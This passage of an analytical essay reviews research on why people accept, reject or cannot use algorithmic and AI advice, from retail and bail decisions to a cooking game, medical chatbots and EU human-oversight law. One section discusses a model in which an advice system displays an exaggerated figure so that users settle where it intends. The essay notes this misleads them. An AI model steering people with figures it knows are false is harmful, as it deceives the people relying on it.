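Yang and colleagues cite research in which people were more averse to algorithms when they considered a decision subjective. Subjectivity cannot fully explain the aversion, because Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even when the task was predicting romantic attraction.

Sunstein and Gaffe's legal review, *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), traces aversion to several separate mechanisms, including a desire for agency, a negative moral or emotional reaction to being judged by algorithms, a belief that human experts have special knowledge, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and a tendency to forgive people's errors more readily than algorithms'. If they are right, no single remedy will work for everyone. An accuracy record may persuade someone who doesn't know how well an algorithm performs, but it doesn't address the objection of someone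 who thinks a person should make the decision.

### Overruling a model because it is easy to understand

Explaining how a system works increased rejection of its advice at a fashion company. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, ran a field experiment with employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

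For half of the decisions, the recommendation came from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. Employees could see how the rule worked but not how the model did. They accepted the model's recommendations more often and made better decisions with it, even though the rule and the model performed similarly.

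DeStefano and colleagues then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, 10 of whom made these decisions, and arrived at two explanations, the first of which they call overconfident troubleshooting. When the simple rule produced a surprising recommendation, employees could trace it back to the sales figures and come up with a reason to think it was wrong. If the rule sent fewer handbags to a store after three slow weeks, for example, an employee could blame the weather and send more. The employees understood the arithmetic but overestimated how well they understood what drives sales. Brown reports that such overrides led to more frequent stockouts and lower sales and revenue.

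The second explanation is that employees knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. They could not examine the reasons for its advice, so their higher rate of acceptance came more from deference to their colleagues' judgment than from being persuaded by the advice itself.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the two models differed in how easy they were to understand, what data they used and whether coworkers had helped develop them. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the result to coworkers' involvement combined with a model that employees could not interrogate. Employees also had a legitimate reason to doubt a rule that ignored holidays and promotions, but the lower sales suggest that their corrections did more harm than good overall.

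Some overrides depend more on the conditions in which people receive advice than on the advice itself. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied how managers at the clothing retailer Zara responded to recommended prices for clearance sales. According to a summary by IESE Business School, most managers departed from the recommendations more often when they had too many to check. In the experiments on faulty AI reasoning described earlier, by contrast, time pressure made people less likely to overrule the AI. The difference may depend on which option takes less effort. Approving an answer on the screen is quick, but a manager with an established pricing routine may find it quicker to ignore a new tool.

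Zara later gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue their decisions brought in. The managers who had overridden the tool most then followed it more, so some of them had probably not realised how much revenue their overrides lost.

### When rejection improves decisions

Overriding a system that is usually right improves decisions only if the person can recognise when it is wrong.

People sometimes have information that the system lacks. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments did not, because they and the model used the same data, but college advisers often do, because they talk to their students. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that advisers at Georgia State University used such information. The university had randomly assigned 520 students to an advising programme that combined algorithmic warnings with regular reviews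 and targeted support. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with these students and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as telling a student to see an instructor or seek career counselling.

Schechtman and colleagues compared students who looked alike in the data an algorithm could use. If students who received a certain kind of help later had different grades or rates of staying enrolled from those who didn't, the adviser might have chosen them because of something outside the data. Five kinds of help showed such differences, and the researchers estimate that advisers plausibly used information outside the data to target two out of three interventions. The advisers' notes also mentioned students' money problems and personal circumstances.

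Passing the test doesn't prove expertise, because students who got useful help from an adviser at random would also do better than others who looked like them in the data. Schechtman and colleagues also had no access to the risk scores the advisers had seen, so they could not tell when an adviser had departed from one. Their study makes it plausible that advisers know things an algorithm doesn't, but it does not measure whether overriding the algorithm helped. After six years, the programme had raised Georgia State's graduation rate by 7%, but none of the other 10 institutions in the wider trial saw a significant benefit, so other universities cannot count on the same result.

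More direct evidence comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault caused the child welfare tool to display the wrong risk score for some reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about each family, which could have made a wrong score look implausible.

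Bail judges also see things that a risk score leaves out, but many seem to gain little from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

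*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), is more favourable to judges. It analysed a randomised trial in which judges saw a risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment did not make their decisions on cash bail more accurate, and following it automatically would generally have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. The two studies examined different courts and risk tools. The first considered only cases in which judges overrode the algorithm, while the second covered their decisions as a whole. Both relied on statistical estimates, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

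### Knowledge, error and prejudice at the same rate of following

A low rate of following advice does not show why people reject it. Suppose three loan officers each receive recommendations on 50 men and 50 women. For each sex, the system recommends approving 30 applicants and refusing 20, and 80% of each kind of recommendation is right. Each officer overrides 20 recommendations.

The first officer has information about the applicants that the system lacks. The second overrides 10 approvals and 10 refusals at random, divided equally between men and women. The third doesn't trust women to handle money and refuses 20 of the women whom the system would approve.

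| Reason for overriding | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Right decisions | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 14 | 6 | 88 | 30 | 30 |
| Error | 4 | 16 | 68 | 30 | 30 |
| Prejudice | 4 | 16 | 68 | 30 | 10 |

All three officers follow 80% of the advice. The careless officer and the prejudiced one make the same number of right decisions, while the first officer makes a different number. The careless and prejudiced officers can be told apart only by their approvals for each sex.

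People can show this kind of prejudice even when they reject only some of a system's advice. Schechtman and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people followed risk scores selectively, often in ways that amplified existing biases. A person can do this while following most of the advice and believing they have a good reason for each override.

Unequal overrides do not prove prejudice either. If a system underrates women's ability to repay, an officer who recognises this will rightly overturn more refusals for women than for men. To tell whether an officer is correcting the system or favouring women, a bank would have to find out why the officer overrode each recommendation and whether the borrowers approved this way repaid their loans.

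## Wanting to follow advice but being unable to use it

A loan officer may agree with advice to give less weight to postcode and more to repayment history. To follow it, she still has to understand what "less weight" means, work out which decision it implies for each applicant, make that decision instead of her usual one, and check whether her decisions have changed. She can fail at any of these steps.

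### Guidance that people could not apply

Four people in Yang and colleagues' experiment wanted to accept the fairness guidance but could not use it, although they had passed a test on reading the coloured display. One saw several criteria and did not know which to put first. The screen gave the meanings of blue (high income) and red (low income), but no instructions for combining them. If the only attributes that counted in a profile were two blue ones with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and a red one with a weight of −1.2, the model's total would be −0.3. The fair answer would then be "low", but someone who counted the colours would answer "high" because there were more blue attributes than red.

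Another participant could not follow the guidance because they did not understand why the AI had produced it. Someone who doesn't know why a fair judge would rate one self-employed man as a high earner can't tell which of his attributes should count when rating the next person. Understanding the reason would matter less for a recommendation on a single case, which a person can adopt without applying it to others.

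Some people who saw only their bias figures were also unable to use them, and most of these said they did not know how to change their decisions. One had tried to follow the advice without knowing how, even though they said in another answer that they had noticed their own bias about occupation and education. With the sample screen's figures of 25.4% and 12.2%, for example, a participant would have to find about eight more high earners among the roughly 55 non-White people they had marked as low, but the figures do not show which people those are.

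Yang and colleagues conclude that the colours gave some people too much information and the percentages gave others too little. They see the confusion as a step towards fairer decisions but do not show that the confused participants later made fairer decisions.

### A kitchen without its chef

The most detailed evidence on this response comes from a computer game about running a burger kitchen. *Improving Human Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) used the game to study advice that people have to fit into a longer plan. Players assign virtual workers to chop, cook and plate each burger, in that order, and try to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. They learn how fast a worker is only by giving that worker tasks.

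In the harder version of the experiment, 1,011 people played two rounds with a chef, a sous-chef and a server. The chef then left, and they played four more rounds with the other two workers. The best possible time without the chef was 34 steps. For these four rounds, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no tip or one of three tips:

- "Server should cook twice", which an algorithm had chosen.
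- "Server should cook once", which earlier players had picked from a list as the most useful tip for others.
- "Sous-chef should plate twice", which came from a simple count of what a perfect player does most often.

In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri report that 19% of the people given the algorithm's tip reached the optimum in the last round, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group. Yet only 24–48% of the people given that tip, depending on the round, had the server cook twice, as the tip advised. Among those given the earlier players' tip, 83–88% followed it by having the server cook once. Nobody knew whether their tip came from an algorithm or from people, so algorithm aversion cannot explain the gap.

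The earlier players' tip was less persuasive than the 83–88% adoption rate suggests. People who saw no tip were about as likely to have the server cook once, so most of those who "adopted" the tip would probably have played that way anyway.

Following the algorithm's tip was also not enough to benefit from it. Finishing in the optimal 34 steps required having the server cook twice, so everyone who reached the optimum had followed the tip. More people followed it each round, which suggests that the 48% refers to the last round. If so, about 60% of those who followed the tip in that round (29 out of every 48) still did not reach the optimum.

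### Why the best tip was hard to use

The algorithm chose the tip for its value to someone who could use it. It considered simple rules of the form "in this situation, take this action". For each rule, it went through the recorded games of earlier players, replaced the player's action wherever the rule applied, and averaged this total over the games:

Σₜ Q*(sₜ, aₜ ⊕ ρ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, and aₜ ⊕ ρ is the player's action after any replacement by the rule ρ. Q* is the best result still achievable after that action. The rule with the highest average became the tip. A rule therefore scores well if it corrects the mistakes that worsen the result most, even if it is hard to apply.

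The tip gave only part of the best solution. One player reported that the server took 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef took 8. If the sous-chef cooks three burgers and the server one, cooking takes 36 steps in total. If they cook two each, as the tip advised, it takes 40, so the tip helps only if the player makes good use of the eight steps the sous-chef saves by cooking one fewer burger. In the best solution, the sous-chef also plates twice and the server chops once, but the tip mentioned neither.

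The tip also contradicted what players had just learned, which was never to let the server cook while the chef was there. Using it correctly saved few steps compared with the number a mistake could add. A player could finish in 35 steps with the server cooking only once, and the tip could save only one more. One player took 38 steps with the server cooking once, then 48 in the next round with the server cooking twice.

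"Sous-chef should plate twice" was also part of the best solution, but people who saw it did worse than people who saw no tip. Bastani and colleagues explain that a tip takes players into unfamiliar situations, where they have to learn to act well. Plating comes late in the game, when there is little left to rearrange. People who saw the algorithm's tip usually worked out that the sous-chef should plate more, but people who saw the plating tip did not work out that the server should cook more, one of the other changes the plating tip depends on.

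Bastani and colleagues then tested whether getting more people to follow the algorithm's tip would improve their results. In a follow-up with 1,496 people, they paid some to follow it in the first two rounds without the chef, told others that high-performing players had followed it, and did both for a third group. In the last round, after the payments had stopped, the paid group followed the tip 18 percentage points more often than people who had only seen it, but finished 0.4 steps sooner on average. The group that received both the payment and the message followed it 13 points more often and finished 0.01 steps sooner.

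The researchers think this supports their view that people fail to follow the tip partly because they cannot use it. I think the results support a narrower claim. Payment alone made more people have the server cook twice, so those people had been able to do it but unwilling. They may have lacked the skill to plan the rest of the game around it, but even this is uncertain for the paid group. If the extra 18% of people account for the whole saving, each of them saved about 2.2 steps (0.4 / 0.18), which is a lot when the average time with the tip in the main experiment was only about three steps above the optimum. For the combined treatment, the same calculation gives less than 0.1 steps per person.

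### Six barriers

Lee and Sinchaisri analysed written comments about the algorithm's tip from 247 people who had received it. Some had treated the tip as a rule they had to obey, some as a hint to use the server more, and some as an option to test. Many had ignored it at first. Respondents also mentioned six barriers to using the tip. The researchers then had 60 new people play the game with the same tip and asked whether each barrier had kept them from adopting it at any point.

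| Barrier | Share agreeing | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The tip felt counterintuitive | 65% | Belief in the tip |
| Trying to follow it led to bad outcomes | 57% | Belief in the tip, or skill in using it |
| Trying it out might reduce early pay | 57% | An incentive to experiment |
| It was difficult to work out how to implement | 47% | Knowledge of what to do, or skill in doing it |
| The player lost track of how often the server had cooked | 38% | A way to check |
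| The player was unsure what the tip meant | 25% | Understanding |

Lee and Sinchaisri list difficulty of implementation among the three most common barriers, but worries about pay were more common in their own results.

The written answers show that people who wanted to follow the tip failed at each step of doing so. One player did not understand the instruction and asked, "Does chopping count as cooking?" Another did not know how to fit it into their strategy. A third started to follow it but got lost partway through. A fourth could not keep track of whether the server had cooked, and never had the server cook twice.

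Before each of the four rounds, the 60 players also said whether they intended to follow the tip. Their intentions correlated significantly with what they did only in the last two rounds (r = 0.29 and r = 0.32), and accounted for only 8–10% of the variation in those rounds. There may have been a weaker link earlier, since a correlation among 60 people has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. Players may have been unable to do what they intended, or they may have changed their minds during a round. But the link became detectable as players gained practice, as one would expect if they were learning to carry out their intentions.

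Difficulty using the tip may also have made people less willing to try. Lee and Sinchaisri considered three barriers most important: finding the tip counterintuitive, hard to implement or harmful to one's results. In the first round with the tip, none of these was significantly related to whether players intended to follow it. From the next round on, players who reported any of them were less likely to intend to follow it (correlations of −0.26 to −0.46). Players reported the barriers only after the game, so some may have been justifying a decision to give up. Still, one player quoted in an earlier version of the kitchen study, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), described using the tip in one round and doing worse, trying again and still not doing well, then ignoring it in the last round.

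Other players ignored the tip at first and followed it later. One ignored it for two rounds because the server was slow, and took 38 steps each time. After running into trouble, they tried it and finished in 34 steps in both remaining rounds. Lee and Sinchaisri suggest that a tip can make people aware of an option they return to when their own ideas fail. About half of the players who initially thought the tip was probably flawed agreed that it had shown them something new. Someone looking only at the first round would have classed many such players as rejecters.

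### Chatbots and packing instructions

People also struggle to use good advice outside games. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. They asked participants what they would do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often an internet search or their own knowledge.

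The chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse at this than the control group, and no better at choosing the right course of action.

The advice was lost at two points. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because people left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and in 9 of those the user never added more. People then included only about half of the relevant suggestions in their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so their choices were barely better than picking from the suggestions at random. Like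 the participant who could not rank the fairness criteria, they had several pieces of information and no good way to choose among them.

Some of these people may have rejected a correct suggestion rather than failed to recognise it. They were also imagining symptoms rather than feeling them, and the chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were much weaker than those available in late 2026. A newer chatbot may ask better questions, which would help when users describe their symptoms incompletely, but users would still have to choose among its suggestions.

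A person has to get advice from a chatbot before they can understand it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people make forecasts about running a city. In some rounds, participants had to take an extra step to get advice from a personal AI assistant. Some did not look for the advice, while others tried to get it and failed. Researchers could not tell these two groups apart from their final forecasts alone.

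Warehouse workers receive much more specific instructions, but they also depart from them. At the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm specifies which items go into which box and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. They attribute some departures to packers knowing something the algorithm doesn't. For example, a packer may use a smaller box because the clothes in it can be folded. They attribute others to the complexity of the instructions. A packer may use a larger box because fitting everything into the recommended one is fiddly.

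The researchers then changed the instructions for packages where they expected packers to switch to a larger box, and randomly assigned orders to the new or the old algorithm. Sun and colleagues report that packers switched to larger boxes for 23.8% of these packages under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and that average packing time was 4.5% lower. The packers had no new reason to trust the algorithm, so the change in instructions must have made the difference. But the experiment does not show that packers had been unable to follow the old instructions, since many could probably have fitted the items into the smaller box with enough effort.

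### The best advice and the advice people can follow

When the best advice is hard to follow, a designer may do better to recommend something easier. *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (Dove, Balestra and colleagues, 2020) asked 817 people which kind of advice an app should show. In one version of the question, the better advice gave users a 90% chance of reaching their goal if they followed it, but only 15% would. The easier advice gave them a 15% chance, and 90% would follow it. Across all versions, 80.5% of participants preferred the better advice.

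The better advice, which people preferred, would help about as many users as the easier advice. Users who did not follow the advice they were given had a 1% chance of reaching their goal, so the better advice would bring 14.4% of all users to their goal (0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 1%) and the easier advice 13.6% (0.90 × 15% + 0.10 × 1%). Dove and colleagues therefore did not test whether people would still prefer the better advice if the easier advice helped many more users.

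The calculation also assumes that advice does no harm to people who fail to follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show that advice which would be the best possible if people followed it completely can leave them worse off than no advice if they follow it only some of the time. In their model, a person follows the recommended policy with probability θ at each step and otherwise does what they usually do:

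π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base

Here π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is the person's usual practice, and π_eff is what they actually do on average.

Suppose a physician's usual treatment is worth 0.50. A system recommends a new drug and then a follow-up step that the drug requires, which together are worth 0.55. If she gives the drug but then does what she would normally do next, the result is −0.45. When she follows each step half the time, she completes both in 25% of cases, gives the drug without the follow-up in another 25%, and keeps to her usual treatment in the remaining 50%:

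0.25 × 0.55 + 0.25 × (−0.45) + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.275

This is little more than half the value of her usual treatment. With these numbers, from one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, the advice helps only if she follows each step more than 95% of the time. Otherwise, the system should recommend her usual treatment.

The model treats a physician who rejects the follow-up step the same as one who doesn't know how to perform it. This makes sense if θ is fixed and the only question is what to recommend. But training could raise θ for a willing physician who lacks the skill, and the new drug might then be the right recommendation.

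The model also assumes that someone who departs from advice falls back on their usual practice, whereas someone who tries to follow it and fails may do something that is neither usual nor recommended. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more general description that covers this possibility:

a ~ P(· | r, x)

The person may take any action a, with probabilities that depend on the recommendation r and the situation x. For instance, a driver who receives a target acceleration may produce a different one. Because any action is possible, a designer needs data on what people do after each recommendation in each kind of situation.

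For numerical advice, a designer could instead exaggerate. Liu and Sinchaisri calculate what an adviser should recommend to someone who gives it only partial weight. If the person consults no other AI, the answer is

S = r + (r − μ₀) / r_A

where S is the recommendation, r is the estimate the adviser wants the person to reach, μ₀ is the person's own first estimate, and r_A is their trust in the advice relative to that estimate. Suppose a loan officer puts the risk of default at 40%, the system's real estimate is 60%, and she trusts both equally, so r_A is 1. The system should then display 80%, and she will settle on 60%. But if she accepts the displayed figure completely, she will be 20 points too high, and the bank will have misled her. Exaggeration is also no help to someone who cannot work out what an instruction means.

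Pension choices offer some evidence of what is lost when people follow only part of the advice they receive. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), all participants received AI recommendations for a portfolio. For several characteristics, about 28–40% of the difference between recommendations carried over to the portfolios people chose. The study detected no such carryover for how concentrated the portfolios were or for their expected return relative to risk. These qualities depend on how the investments fit together, so people who adopt only some of a recommended portfolio can easily lose them. Participants may have chosen to depart from the advice, but the loss resembles that of the kitchen players who had the server cook twice without changing the rest of their plan.

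By the last round of the kitchen game, people given the algorithm's tip were significantly faster on average than people given the earlier players' easier tip, even though far fewer of them followed it. Players had four rounds to practise and lost only a small bonus when they failed. A physician trying an unfamiliar treatment may have no chance to practise, and failure may have more serious consequences.

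### Why inability looks like rejection in the records

Two of the players Lee and Sinchaisri quote have identical records. In the four rounds without the chef, both had the server cook once, twice, once and once, and finished in 38, 40, 36 and 38 steps. One wrote that they did not really know how to implement the tip or what it implied. The other wrote that they had needed more steps when they tried the tip than when they ignored it. Judging by the records, both players seem to have tried the advice and rejected it, but only the second describes deciding to reject it. Even that player may have had a bad round because they did not know how to use the tip.

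People who are unable to use advice can also appear to follow it successfully. Two other players had the server cook once in the first of these rounds and twice in each of the rest. One then finished in 34 steps every time. The other took 40 or 41 steps and could not work out how to finish in fewer than 40. Both would score the same on a measure of how often people follow advice.

Asking people what they intend before they act, as Lee and Sinchaisri did, distinguishes some people who are unwilling to follow advice from those who are unable to. Experiments can distinguish others. If people follow advice more often when paid to, at least some of them had been able but unwilling to follow it. If they follow it more often when given help carrying it out, such as a counter showing how often the server has cooked, but no new reason to believe it, some of them had probably been willing but unable.

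Bastani and colleagues came closest to this second test with a version of the game that introduced players to the tip gradually. By the last round, the gradual introduction had not meaningfully increased the share of players who followed the tip, whereas payment had. This suggests that unwillingness, more than inability, kept players from the simple act of having the server cook twice.

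## What the law asks of human reviewers and what they do in practice

European Union law relies on what it calls human oversight to catch the errors of automated systems: a person monitors the system and can correct, override or stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to hire people or assess their creditworthiness, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to be discriminated against.

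### What an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, a high-risk system must enable the person overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor how it is working
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

A loan officer, for example, would need to know that a credit score is less reliable for self-employed applicants and have a way to approve someone the system would refuse. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

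Both articles mainly concern what the overseer is able to do. The Act does not set a share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a bank could provide a clear override button that nobody ever uses. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) criticised the draft Act for demanding effective oversight while giving little guidance on how to achieve it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard because, in the theory behind the fairness guidance, knowing about a bias is only one of several steps needed to correct it.

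As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

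Systems already on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2026 and use it for years without having to meet these duties. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The European Commission had also asked them for standards on human oversight. The European Union also softened a more general duty on training, so organisations must now take measures to help their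 staff understand AI well enough but no longer have to ensure that they do.

### When a human's involvement is real

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

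If a loan officer makes the decision herself and uses a score as one of several considerations, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not cover it. A bank might therefore be tempted to have someone approve every score without reading it. To prevent this, European data protection regulators, quoted by Laux, require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under their guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

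The leading court ruling is the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it declined to give details. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, applicants would have had no right to an explanation from the agency, and the lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how it was calculated.

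The ruling makes the degree of reliance on a score legally important, but how often reviewers follow the score does not show how carefully they reviewed the files. If a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, its officers may still have checked each file and agreed with the score, which is the kind of review the regulators have in mind. An officer who often overrides the score makes it easier for the bank to show that a person decides, even if she does so out of prejudice.

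The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The paper suggests that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should, as a precaution, treat the system as if it were deciding alone and provide effective oversight accordingly. The paper offers practical advice, and the EDPS says it does not interpret the law. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to classify suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

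### How each response defeats oversight

The EDPS paper is mostly about organisations' mistaken assumptions, for example that reviewers have real authority, know when to intervene and want to protect the people affected. Polish job centres show how the first assumption can fail. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

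In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set targets for the number issued. In the Basque Country, police and judges used a tool that estimates the risk of severe partner violence. Many reportedly had too little training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically.

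Each response to advice undermines a different part of what Article 14 is supposed to achieve.

| Response | What fails | What happens to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting through deference | Monitoring the system and resisting automation bias | The reviewer does not look for them |
| Questioning while following | Overriding or reversing wrong output | The reviewer suspects them but leaves them in place |
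| Rejecting | Protection from the reviewer's own mistakes and bias | The reviewer may correct some and add others |
| Inability to use advice | Interpreting the output and acting on it | The reviewer has authority but cannot use it well |

Reviewers may accept AI advice because they trust it, lack confidence in themselves or find it an effort to check. Others may doubt the advice but follow it anyway because of their employer's rules or fear of blame. A reviewer who rejects good advice, by contrast, is using a power the law gives her. Article 14 requires that she be able to override the system, but it does not distinguish between overrides based on better information and those based on prejudice.

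Someone who can't use advice because she doesn't understand what a score means ends up deciding alone. She can't tell when the score is wrong, and she loses the benefit of it when it is right. Explanations do not always solve this. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when the system's recommendation was wrong and came with an easily understood explanation.

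### The European Commission's experiment

Researchers at the European Commission tested whether professional reviewers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and in a longer 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

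The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which an imaginary project turned into 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" systems used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" ones left out gender and nationality. The generic systems strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

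The reviewers were 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair AI and 477 from a generic one. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told people with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

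This warning made no detectable difference. The professionals followed the fair and generic systems about equally and rated them equally fair. With either system, they chose the applicant with a much better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the advice had so little influence overall, a modest difference between the two systems would have been hard to detect.

Following the advice would have earned the professionals more, as these averages show.

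| Outcome | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid by the applicants that bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Units repaid if bankers had followed every recommendation | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed by the applicants that recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed if recruiters had followed every recommendation | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. The table probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the systems had been trained on the same people the professionals were choosing between, whereas a bank's system has to predict the behaviour of new applicants.

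### Effects on gender and nationality bias

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. In a regression that controlled for applicants' other characteristics, they chose a woman over a man about 54% of the time, 4.2 percentage points above an even chance. Italians were 2.8 points below an even chance, but this difference was not statistically significant. Professionals also favoured applicants of their own nationality by 3.5 points. By these estimates, German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals did so about 51% of the time.

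With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The generic AI pushed choices towards men, but the two publications differ on how far. The conference paper says it turned the bias against men into a bias against women. One section of the later report says it only reduced the bias against men, though the same report finds a reversal among male professionals. The researchers plot these effects but give no figures for them. A reversal would require a shift of more than 4.2 percentage points, which is about the same as the effect of the AI's strongest recommendations.

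The generic AI increased discrimination against Italians, especially among Italian professionals, who had not discriminated against fellow Italians when deciding alone. The fair AI ignored nationality, but it did not remove the German professionals' preference for Germans.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by a biased AI. The professionals probably did block much of it, because the AI gave great weight to being male and they would have favoured men far more if they had accepted all its recommendations. But they did this by giving little weight to advice in general. They gave equally little to the fair AI's advice, so they do not seem to have recognised discrimination and corrected it.

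The professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain gender or nationality were also more likely to choose people of that gender or nationality. Advice from either AI neither weakened nor strengthened this influence much. This weakens the objection that prejudiced users could treat a fair AI's advice as a neutral baseline and adjust it more precisely towards the people they prefer.

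The conference paper describes the professionals' low rate of following the advice as algorithm aversion. Establishing algorithm aversion in the strict sense would require showing that they would have followed the same advice from a person, which the experiment did not test. They may have found the grades unhelpful or preferred their own judgment.

The professionals in the experiment also saw only the characteristics that the researchers had collected for the AI, and they could not speak to applicants or ask for documents. The results are therefore better evidence of how reviewers respond to a biased system than of what they can add when they know more about a case than the system does.

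EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early news article by the Commission team behind the study, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" in line with their discriminatory preferences. The final paper supports "largely ignored" only if the phrase allows for some influence, because the grades did affect choices and the generic AI changed who was selected. The article's wording also suggests that people used their preferences to decide when to ignore the advice, but the final analysis found that preferences mattered, though no more with AI than without it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), by the same team, instead emphasised that people were just as likely to follow either kind of AI. This is accurate, but a reader could easily miss that people seldom changed their choices in response to either one.

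### Company interests before fairness

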